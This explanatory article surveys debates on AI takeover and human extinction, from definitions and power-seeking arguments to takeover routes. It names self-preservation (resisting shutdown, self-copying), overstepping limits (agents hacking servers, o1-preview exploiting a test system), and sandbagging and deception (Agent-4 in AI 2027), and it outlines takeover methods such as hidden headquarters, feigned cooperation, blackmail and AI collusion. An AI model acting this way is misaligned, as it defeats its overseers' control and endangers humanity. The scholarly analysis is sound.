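# AI takeover and human extinction: how a superintelligence could overpower humanity, and whether people would survive

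## What counts as AI takeover and as human extinction

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems that their makers do not control gain effectively all power over the world. Researchers who study AI risk have long asked whether this could happen and what would become of people if it did, and computer scientists, philosophers and the companies that build AI disagree about the answers. Human extinction is the outcome that draws the most attention, but it is a separate event, since people could survive a takeover or die out without one.

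Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning, research and persuasion. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is not superintelligent. The term describes an AI's abilities, not its aims. A misaligned AI has aims that seriously conflict with what its developers intended, however capable or limited it is. In a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. That looks like misalignment on a small scale, though the agents were not superintelligent.

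### Where the idea comes from

Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments, goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to soon surpass people and eventually "to take control". The best-known account of how this could happen came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on, in what Good called an intelligence explosion. Good was hopeful at the time, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though his condition was that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". By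 1998 he had lost that hope. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the filmmaker James Barrat, describes a biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction" and wrote that international competition would keep anyone from preventing a machine takeover.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humans could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further in their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title implies that takeover would mean extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September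 2025 during the debate over the book. Greenblatt accepts that a takeover would strip people of power but finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

### Takeover and the loss of power

Greenblatt defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all the power of every civilisation that began on Earth. The AIs must be going egregiously against their developers' intentions, with no other group of people controlling them. The definition excludes cases where AIs buy this power from people in deals that they largely keep.

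Under these conditions, a general who conquers the world with obedient AIs has carried out a human coup, not an AI takeover. There is also no takeover if people gradually trade away control and the AIs deliver what they promised in return, though the result might look much the same. Greenblatt also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humanity, such as minds copied from human brains, hold an appreciable share of the power.

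Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, start from the other end and ask what people would lose. They distinguish three endpoints:

- **Human extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse:** people may survive, but they have lost for good the means to keep or restore a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent human disempowerment:** people lose all meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, along with every realistic way of getting it back. They may be healthy and prosperous the whole time.

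A takeover would normally disempower people, but people could also be disempowered without one. The Sienickis describe a slow form of disempowerment in which institutions hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more capable or more reliable. Each handover may be sensible on its own, but people eventually keep only formal authority, with no practical way to use it. Greenblatt would not call this a takeover, because no AI has seized anything, but the Sienickis consider it as much an endpoint as extinction.

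A takeover could also happen without disempowering anyone permanently, for example if an AI ruled for ten years and then broke down. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points to an awkward consequence of definitions that depend on how the future actually turns out. For a long time after a seizure of power that looked permanent, people living through it could only predict that it would last.

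### Existential catastrophe

Existential catastrophe, the broadest of the terms, means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord counts extinction as one of three main types, according to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Human extinction*. The other types leave people alive. Greaves's examples include an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild. As a working benchmark, Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. The word "premature" is needed because the universe will not support life forever, so humanity will eventually die out whatever happens.

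Greaves doubts that human extinction would always be an existential catastrophe. If other intelligent and sentient beings, possibly AIs, took humanity's place and lived well, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The same might be true if the successors were AIs that felt nothing but went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. The Sienickis class extinction as existential because they assume humanity's prospects would end with it, but they accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification. On one coherent reading, then, AIs could take over and every human could die without an existential catastrophe. Anyone who cares about the people now alive will therefore want to ask about extinction separately.

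Extinction without takeover is easier to picture. A group of people could use a perfectly obedient AI to help make a disease that kills everyone, themselves included. The AI would have followed its instructions and never taken power.

### Direct and indirect routes

A takeover could end in extinction in two broad ways. On a direct route, the AI kills people on purpose. For example, an AI that expected people to shut it down might release a lethal virus to kill everyone who could. On an indirect route, people die as a side effect of what AIs do. For example, AIs might build factories and power plants across the planet until the waste heat boiled the oceans.

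In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt lists three reasons why people might die. AIs might kill to gain or keep power. They might also want people dead for its own sake, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Both of those reasons are direct. The third is industrial expansion, the very fast growth of factories, power plants and computers that AIs could run without people, and it is mostly indirect. An AI that foresees the deaths and builds anyway still causes them indirectly, since the deaths don't serve its aims. But Greenblatt also includes killing people who are mildly in the way of this expansion, which is a borderline case because the AI decides to kill them, though its aim is growth.

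The indirect route is an old idea in this field. The Singularity Institute, the former name of Yudkowsky's organisation, dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and saw the danger in competition for the scarce resources that people need to stay alive. The chapter on "direct and indirect" risk in the Sienickis' paper instead covers whether the harm comes from an AI acting by itself, from a person misusing one, or from the organisation around it.

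### Hard cases

If AIs took over the whole planet but left ten thousand people in a guarded valley, fed and healthy, nobody in this debate would call that extinction. Greenblatt considers a similar case in which an AI boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while people survive in a shelter. The people in the valley would have lost all say over the future, so this would be permanent disempowerment and, on most views, an existential catastrophe. Billions of people could die first and it still wouldn't be extinction as long as some survived, so whether humanity goes extinct is a poor measure of how many people die.

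The definitions differ on whether humanity goes extinct if an AI scans everyone's brain, runs the copies on computers as "uploads", and disposes of the bodies. For Greenblatt, the answer depends on consent. Being uploaded doesn't count as death if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection, so the whole species could move into computers without going extinct. But if the AI scans people who would object, each scan is a death, and scanning everyone is extinction even if the uploads remember being human. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's strictly biological definition, humanity is extinct with or without consent, because no living *Homo sapiens* remains.

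The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. Greenblatt mentions an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that people strongly approve of it. He counts a change made without informed consent as death if the victim would have thought it about as bad as dying, or if it turns the victim into an extremely different person. By that definition, humanity could be extinct with eight billion people still living. The Sienickis would count those people as alive and the species as intact, though about as disempowered as it could be. Greenblatt's definition is closer to what people usually want to know when they ask whether they would survive, but nobody could apply it just by counting the living, because it depends on what each person would have accepted on reflection.

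Greenblatt sets a limit of 300 years. If the population dwindles after a takeover and the last person dies 250 years later, this counts as extinction provided the takeover caused it, but if the last person dies in year 310, it does not. Any cut-off produces odd results like this, but without one every takeover would eventually end in "extinction". The Sienickis set no limit and ask each analyst to state the period used. They also argue that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, since the step from infertility to the last death depends on assumptions about biology and about what technology could still do. By this definition, a world containing only a few thousand childless old people would be on its way to extinction but not yet extinct.

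The last case is one where humanity chooses its own end or transformation. Greenblatt does not call it extinction if people decide, with full information, to cease to exist when they could have gone on, or to turn themselves into very inhuman beings. The biological definition counts both as extinction because the species is gone. But under that definition, extinction may not always be a disaster. In an older thought experiment from *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, natural selection turns humans over millions of years into a wiser and more altruistic species. It is hard to see what anyone should regret about *Homo sapiens* vanishing in this way.

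Unlike evolution, however, an AI in charge of the world might ask people for permission before changing them, and this makes Greenblatt's exception harder to apply. A superintelligence is by definition far better at persuasion than any human. If everyone agreed to be transformed after talking to one, an outsider would struggle to tell whether they had made an informed choice or been talked into it. The same doubt applies if a population stops having children under AI rule.

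In simpler scenarios, such as a virus or an overheated planet killing everyone within a few years, humanity is extinct under every definition.

### Why extinction takes a longer argument

Anyone who argues that AIs could take over has to explain how they would get power and why people could not stop them. Anyone who also argues that humans would go extinct must explain why there would be no survivors anywhere. The Sienickis stress that people live scattered across the globe, that they depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and that some of them could adapt to its loss. A disaster could disrupt the whole world without bringing down civilisation, or bring down civilisation without killing everyone.

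The Sienickis set out the steps as a chain. A hazard involving AI has serious effects in the real world. The effects spread widely, and attempts to stop them fail, leading to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. The outcome is existential only if preservation or recovery then fails too. The virus would have to get out and spread across continents despite vaccines and quarantine. It would then have to reach the remote islands and sealed bunkers, or leave the people there unable to carry on. Evidence for one step gives little support to the next. For example, proof that an AI can help to design a pathogen is almost no evidence that the pathogen would reach the islands. The Sienickis allow that steps can merge or drop out, and that in the case of extinction the last step can only be a failure of preservation, since nobody would be left to recover.

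The same structure appears in the arithmetic. Call the catastrophe C, and let Q be the chance of avoiding every permanent endpoint once C has happened. The risk that runs through the catastrophe is then

P(C) × (1 − Q).

In an invented example where the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the chance of coming through it is 70%, the chance of reaching an endpoint through catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The Sienickis add a separate term for endpoints that arrive without any catastrophe, such as slow disempowerment. They put no numbers into the formula, and it is not evidence that any of these things would happen. It does separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of coming through it. If C is takeover and extinction is the only endpoint, the chance of extinction through takeover cannot exceed the chance of takeover, and a person can consistently think takeover likely and extinction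 unlikely.

The chain fits a pandemic or a collapse of the power grid better than a superintelligence, because its later links assume that people are still free to hide, isolate themselves or rebuild. After a takeover in Greenblatt's sense, the AIs hold effectively all the power, and survivors in a bunker recover only if the AIs let them. Greenblatt starts from this point in the Redwood Research notes and says that AIs with that much power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably through industrial expansion. The resilience of scattered human populations still matters during the struggle for power, but afterwards survival depends on whether the AIs have any reason, even a very small one, to let people live.

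## Why a superintelligence might try to take power

The usual argument that a superintelligence would try to take power begins with the prediction that companies will build very capable AIs that pursue goals, and that some of those goals will differ from what people want. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to take power from people, who might switch it off or want the same resources for something else. The argument does not depend on the AI hating people or enjoying ruling them.

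Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a detailed version that critics often work from. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that make and carry out plans, that understand what power over people would do for those plans, and that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power today, such as research, strategy or persuasion.
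2. People have strong incentives to build and use these AIs.
3. It is much harder to build such AIs so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the AIs in use do seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. The problem grows until AIs have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
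6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives a rough probability for each premise. Greaves's doubts about whether losing humanity is always a catastrophe concern the last premise. Whether AIs could win is a question about their abilities, and the rest of the argument is about their motives.

### Whether companies will build AIs that pursue goals

An AI pursues a goal, in the modest sense used here, if it compares plans by their likely results and carries out the one it rates highest, whether or not it feels anything. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales discusses the objection that nothing can have goals, even in this sense, unless it can "give a damn", which may require a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks the objection should carry some weight but doubts that it is decisive, since an AI might be goal-driven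 enough to cause trouble without caring in that way.

Companies have clear commercial reasons to build such AIs. In a 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power, Carlsmith points out that an AI able to run a company, or to do a week of programming alone, has to plan and stick to its plan. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model is not much of an agent by itself, but can become one inside software that lets it draw up a plan, act on it and adjust to what happens. Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a US commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI first. They don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, but warn that an attempt to get there first could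 start a race to the bottom on safety.

The better objection is that most useful work takes little time. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to seize a data centre and put it to use, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs that care about the indefinite future. But some jobs take years, such as growing a company or managing retirement savings. Training might also produce long-term aims that nobody asked for. For example, an AI that learned to be harmless could come to want to minimise harm in the distant future too. It would be surprising if no company built an AI with long-term goals, though AIs without such goals could do a lot of useful work.

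### Whether its goals would be the wrong ones

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence need not come with wisdom and kindness, though people tend to expect it to. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any ...". Here "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's 2014 book has almost the same wording, which the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) quotes.

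Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might not discover what is right and do it, even if a fully rational being would, because a being can be highly intelligent without being fully rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it falls on a future Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning, and so could an AI that lacked whatever it takes to be moved by moral truths.

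The thesis is only about what is possible. It gives no reason to expect that any particular AI will have bad goals, so that part of the argument depends on how people train AIs. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts the argument as a whole, reviews the evidence in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Developers rewarded one AI when few unwatered tomatoes were visible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They had rewarded the wrong thing. In another experiment, the reward was fine but the AI learned the wrong lesson from it. It learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers moved it to a place full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

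Thorstad objects that these were very simple systems, and that the argument needs much worse misalignment than they display. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it is no threat. In a famous example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer cures. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do that, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He therefore doubts that a superintelligence would take "cure cancer quickly" to mean "at any cost" when a fairly weak model does not.

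A superintelligence would probably understand what people mean by "harm", but it might not care about avoiding it. Carlsmith, in a later essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that an AI can know what the word means without being moved by it. Somewhat reassuringly, he adds that today's AIs learn human concepts early in training, which makes it more likely that their motives will be built around those concepts. Thorstad's test can't show whether an AI cares about harm or only understands it, because an AI that wanted to disempower people would have every reason to give the same answer as one that didn't. Some mismatch between an AI's goals and its developers' intentions is close to certain, but whether a dramatic mismatch is likely is an open question.

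### Why power helps with almost any goal

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the case for this premise in *The basic AI drives* (2008). His example in a talk about the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if someone unplugs it, so it will try to prevent that. It plays better with faster hardware and better algorithms, so it will try to get them. It will also guard its goal against tampering, since a robot that stopped caring about chess would play less of it. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that an AI would have them unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

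Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming smarter, getting better technology, and acquiring resources.

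Suppose a company tells a superintelligence to make paperclips, and it ends up wanting only to make as many as possible. It would have a reason to stop its owners from switching it off or retraining it to make staples, because either would mean fewer paperclips. It could make more paperclips with more intelligence, better machines, and more steel, energy and land. People use those resources, and they might also interfere. The AI might be helpful for years, because a company that trusted it would give it more factories. In Bostrom's account, it would turn on people as soon as it expected that doing so would produce more paperclips.

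Giving the AI a limited goal doesn't obviously fix this. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then use more resources to check its count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if using more resources has no downside for the AI and it has nothing better to do, it might never stop. This assumes the AI values even tiny gains in certainty, whereas a person who wanted 32 paperclips would stop once they were reasonably sure they had them.

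Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as Bales reports. LeCun has long argued that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would have no such urge unless somebody built it in. This is a good reply to films about robot rebellions, and Bostrom would agree with much of it. He warns against reading human passions into AIs, and dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for that reason. Bostrom remarks that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but most people file one because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want. The paperclip AI would likewise take power because power would help it make paperclips. To rule that out, LeCun would need to show that the AI's goals would never make power worth having.

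### From having a reason to making the attempt

The most serious philosophical criticism starts from that point. Thorstad separates three claims that are often treated as one: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first is easy to accept, but the argument depends on the third. Thorstad says he would find money very useful but still wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might likewise want more power without wanting it at humanity's expense. Carlsmith now concedes part of this, writing that his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague.

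Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in which an AI moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. They define the power of being in state s roughly as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the AI could collect over time starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the AI might have. γ, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite for a very patient AI. They prove that a state with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

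In a simplified example, an AI can either be shut down for good or settle in one of four rooms, and nobody knows which of the five outcomes it will value most. If each is equally likely to be its favorite, there is only a one-in-five chance that it will prefer shutdown. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents tend to avoid being switched off, and they conjectured that very patient ones would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

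Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With 20 such states and the four rooms, the same counting method predicts that the AI will go to Dreamland 20 times out of 24. Either this is right and the danger is easy to fix, or it's absurd because a clever AI would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will do. Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. An AI that gives shutdown a value of 3 and everything else 2 or less will shut itself down, whatever most rearrangements of those numbers would favour.

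Tarsney defends a narrower claim. He assumes no particular kind of reward and treats an AI's goals as randomly drawn, to represent complete ignorance about them. He concludes that power is useful for most goals in this sense, but that this often predicts little about what an agent will do, because in many situations nobody can rank its options by power without knowing what it wants. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger if it has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the extreme case, an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most wanted, whatever that was.

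The premise is therefore weak for ordinary AIs and stronger for the superintelligence that worries people most. But developers know something about the goals they train into an AI, and an AI that objects to seizing power in itself could still refuse to do it, even if it could take over the whole world. *Scenario* (2024), from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI's long-term effects, reaches a similar conclusion about the wider case. It rates the argument from powerful agents with bad goals as the most suggestive of those it reviews, "though not watertight".

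### Why total control and not a modest share

Even an AI that wanted more power might be content with some of it. Carlsmith's 2025 essay compares the AI's best plan for taking power with its best plan for cooperating, and the same comparison works for an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She would weigh how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job. An AI's choice can be put in the same terms. Let p be its estimate of the chance that a takeover would succeed. Let S be the value it puts on success, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about getting there, F the value of failure, and C the value of its best cooperative option. It has reason to try when

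p × S + (1 − p) × F > C.

For example, if S is 100, F is 0 and C is 60, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of success for trying to take power to be worthwhile. If people treat it well enough to raise C to 95, it needs a better than 95% chance. Laws and decent wages together keep most people honest in this way, and Carlsmith thinks the same combination could work on AIs, at least up to a point.

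Takeover becomes a serious concern when an AI's chance of success is close to 1. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world, would have little reason to fear failure. If it had many ways to take over, it could also choose one that avoided whatever it objected to. It would then have reason to take over if it valued control even slightly more than the best deal people could offer. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have such a lead if progress were very fast, but not at all obvious, since slightly weaker AIs could watch it and defend against it. Those AIs might also join it in taking over.

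An AI that took only a modest share of resources would leave people able to switch it off or build a rival. It would also leave resources unused, and Bostrom expects these to become very easy to gather once an AI can build probes that copy themselves and spread through space. Even an AI that cared only about one planet could use material from elsewhere to defend it. Bostrom allows exceptions for AIs that lack that technology or face rivals of similar strength.

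In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that companies will not end up with easygoing AIs. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards an AI for noticing mistakes, backing up and trying another way, and Yudkowsky thinks these habits make it persistent in general. During a security test in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into software that had failed to start. It looked around the network, found a badly configured system that controlled the test, and started a new copy of the software that gave it the answer. Stockfish, a chess program, likewise defends its pawns without caring about them, because searching for winning moves leads it to do so.

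These examples are better evidence that AIs persist at their tasks than that they have ambitions beyond them. Stockfish never tries to acquire a second computer, because it searches only through chess moves, and o1-preview was still trying to get the answer its testers had asked for. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with a hundred tangled goals will probably have at least one that always benefits from a little more energy, and that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been observed, and the lazy AI could decline to build the hard-working one if it disliked the likely consequences.

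Carlsmith's answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that an AI doesn't need perfect goals to be safe. It needs to refuse options like deceiving its developers or seizing power, even when they would serve its other goals, and it could do this reliably enough while thinking in strange ways. Image-recognition programs make mistakes no person would make, and people still find them useful. The weak point, which Carlsmith admits, is that an AI might find a route to power that its scruples don't cover, or that the scruples might fail in a situation unlike anything in its training. (Carlsmith wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic.)

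Bales guesses that AIs won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. His paper is mostly about whether AIs gaining power would lead to people losing it. One party can gain power without another losing it, as when a basketball coach directs a willing team for its own good. But AIs could disempower people by controlling them illegitimately, taking away their ability to build decent lives, or leaving humanity with no say in where civilisation goes. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AIs, and he considers the case for expecting such powerful AIs speculative.

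### What current AIs show about motive

Current AIs sometimes misbehave in ways that look like power-seeking. In the essay on Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith mentions models willing to deceive people, copy themselves out of their developers' control, hide their abilities or resist shutdown. Mostly they seemed to be trying to finish a task or follow a recognisable aim such as being helpful, roughly as Yudkowsky's account of persistence would predict. But some of the results might mean that a model had come to want power or survival for its own sake.

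Carlsmith had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a strange long-term goal like the paperclip AI's, though he thought this could change fast. He also complained that people who worry about alignment count each failure as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many times AIs behave well in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

Fairly basic training methods have produced good behaviour that mostly carries over to somewhat unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith hopes this will stay true at least until AIs can do much of the research on making later AIs safe. But he thinks it plausible that AIs' underlying motives are strange and could lead to odder behaviour than anyone has seen yet.

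No test so far has put an AI in a position where it could take over the world and get away with it. An AI that cooperates only because it would lose a fight could behave exactly like one that cares about people, until it expected to win. Yudkowsky similarly argues that we can learn little from unambitious people's lack of interest in ruling the universe, because nobody has ever offered it to them.

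## How a superintelligence could overpower its creators and everyone else

An AI with a reason to take power would start from a weak position. It would be a program running on a company's computers, with no body and no legal right to own anything, and the company could switch it off. Writers who think it could still win mostly argue that a superintelligence could use its intelligence to gain money, allies and machines faster than people could respond. Some add that AIs could become about as numerous as people, and then might not need to be smarter than them.

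### From thinking to control of the physical world

*Superintelligence 8* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises a list from Bostrom's 2014 book of six abilities that would help an AI take over the world: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Bostrom calls one of these a superpower only if the AI is much better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. The AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because skill at AI research might let it develop the others.

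An AI could probably affect the physical world most easily by paying people to act for it. If it can program or trade, it can earn money, and people will put up buildings or run laboratory tests for a customer they have never met. Holden Karnofsky (2022) notes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that you generally don't have to turn up in person to rent computers.

AIs could use persuasion to get things they couldn't buy. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit people by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by promising, perhaps honestly, to treat their helpers well after winning. They could also break into computers to steal money and computing power, or to hide. A company's AIs might appear in its records to be working on profitable projects while they were using its servers as a base. AIs could also do research to develop weapons that no army knows how to stop. And if people had already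 put AIs in charge of factories, vehicles and military drones, the AIs wouldn't need to build an army from nothing.

Above all, the AIs would need somewhere safe from being switched off, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Most of the world's AI runs in a limited number of data centres, and people who saw a revolt coming could shut those down or bomb them. A site that officially belonged to a human ally would be much harder to recognise. The AIs there could buy more computers as they earned more money, and after a while they might have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries. Karnofsky admits this is speculative, but he claims that a large population of capable AIs would find some way to avoid shutdown, and he doesn't think anyone should count on a particular way of stopping them.

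### Bostrom's four phases and the decisive lead

Bostrom arranges a takeover into four phases:

1. Researchers build an AI that gets steadily better at helping to improve itself, though people still do most of the work.
2. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement. This sets off an intelligence explosion, during which it may gain whatever superpowers it lacked.
3. It prepares in secret, making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be cooperative and escaping its owners' control if it needs to.
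4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they can't resist.

The takeover scenario assumes that by the time the AI acts openly, it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) reports that Bostrom thinks whether a project gets this advantage depends mainly on the gap between the leading project and the next one. Past technology races had gaps of a few months to a few years. A three-month lead hardly matters if an AI takes five years to go from human level to superintelligence, but if it takes two weeks, the leader will have finished before its rival starts.

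Only the United States had atomic bombs for several years after 1945, and it didn't try to conquer the world with them. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a group of people to use such a lead, partly because people are averse to risk and an AI might not be.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued against this picture in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the tools make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. He also thought that if a firm were on its way to dominating the economy, an army would probably seize its assets before it could take over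 anyone else's. AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller jump in productivity, but their technology would still tend to spread. Christiano was arguing against the idea of a single winner, and Karnofsky cites him for a different scenario, in which AIs throughout the economy turn on people together.

In the discussion under the summary, one reader brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others objected that smallpox and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, replied that an AI would have allies too. He said its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them, "and when the dust settles, somehow the AGI is in charge". (AGI,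 artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI about as capable as a person in all areas.) I think this is a good reply to anyone who imagines robots fighting a united humanity, but it also means the AI's success would depend on people choosing to help it.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky thinks AIs could win without being superintelligent. He imagines AIs that can do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer, and asks how many of them there would be. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained the model could afterwards run a great many copies. Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train the model and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run a copy:

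10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. 300 million is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one.

The result depends on its inputs. In *AI 2027*, the leading company can train a model with about 10²⁸ operations. That much computing would run 3 million copies, rather than 300 million, if each copy needed as much as Karnofsky assumes. The scenario has 300,000 copies in September 2027, but they think about 50 times as fast as a person, so they do as much thinking as roughly 15 million people, still far more than any research organisation has ever employed.

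The arithmetic also doesn't show that the copies would turn against people. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity. Copies of one model would presumably have similar goals, but if 300 million AIs mostly did as people asked, they would make their owners more powerful. Karnofsky also doesn't think people would be safe if they ran only a few human-level AIs, because an escaped AI could then copy itself onto idle computers everywhere. Carl Shulman, another researcher, describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

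### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AIs mainly to speed up AI research. By March 2027 it has Agent-3, which writes code better than any person. Agent-4 follows in September and makes a year of progress every week. Its training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and seeming honest, and it now cares about research and influence but very little about people. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is going to let it design its own successor.

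Then OpenBrain catches it. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when random noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal states suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover. None of this is conclusive, and a Chinese company is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then builds Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4.

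After that, people mostly hand over power themselves. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals. It tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and in Beijing, the Chinese AI says the same about America. Both countries set up zones where AIs run the factories, and by the end of 2028 these zones make a million robots a month. The two AIs secretly agree on a joint successor, which both governments accept as part of a peace deal. In 2030 the successor decides that people are too much in the way of its expansion and kills them.

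The outcome depends most on the committee's vote. In the second ending of "AI 2027", which branches off at that meeting, the committee slows down and people stay in control. Agent-5's charm matters less, since "AI 2027" says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The vote is hard because AI is advancing so fast. In the story, it takes nine months to get from an AI that outdoes every programmer to one that outdoes everyone at everything. "AI 2027" says progress could plausibly be up to five times slower. At that pace, the nine months would become almost four years, and the worried researchers would have much longer to find convincing evidence.

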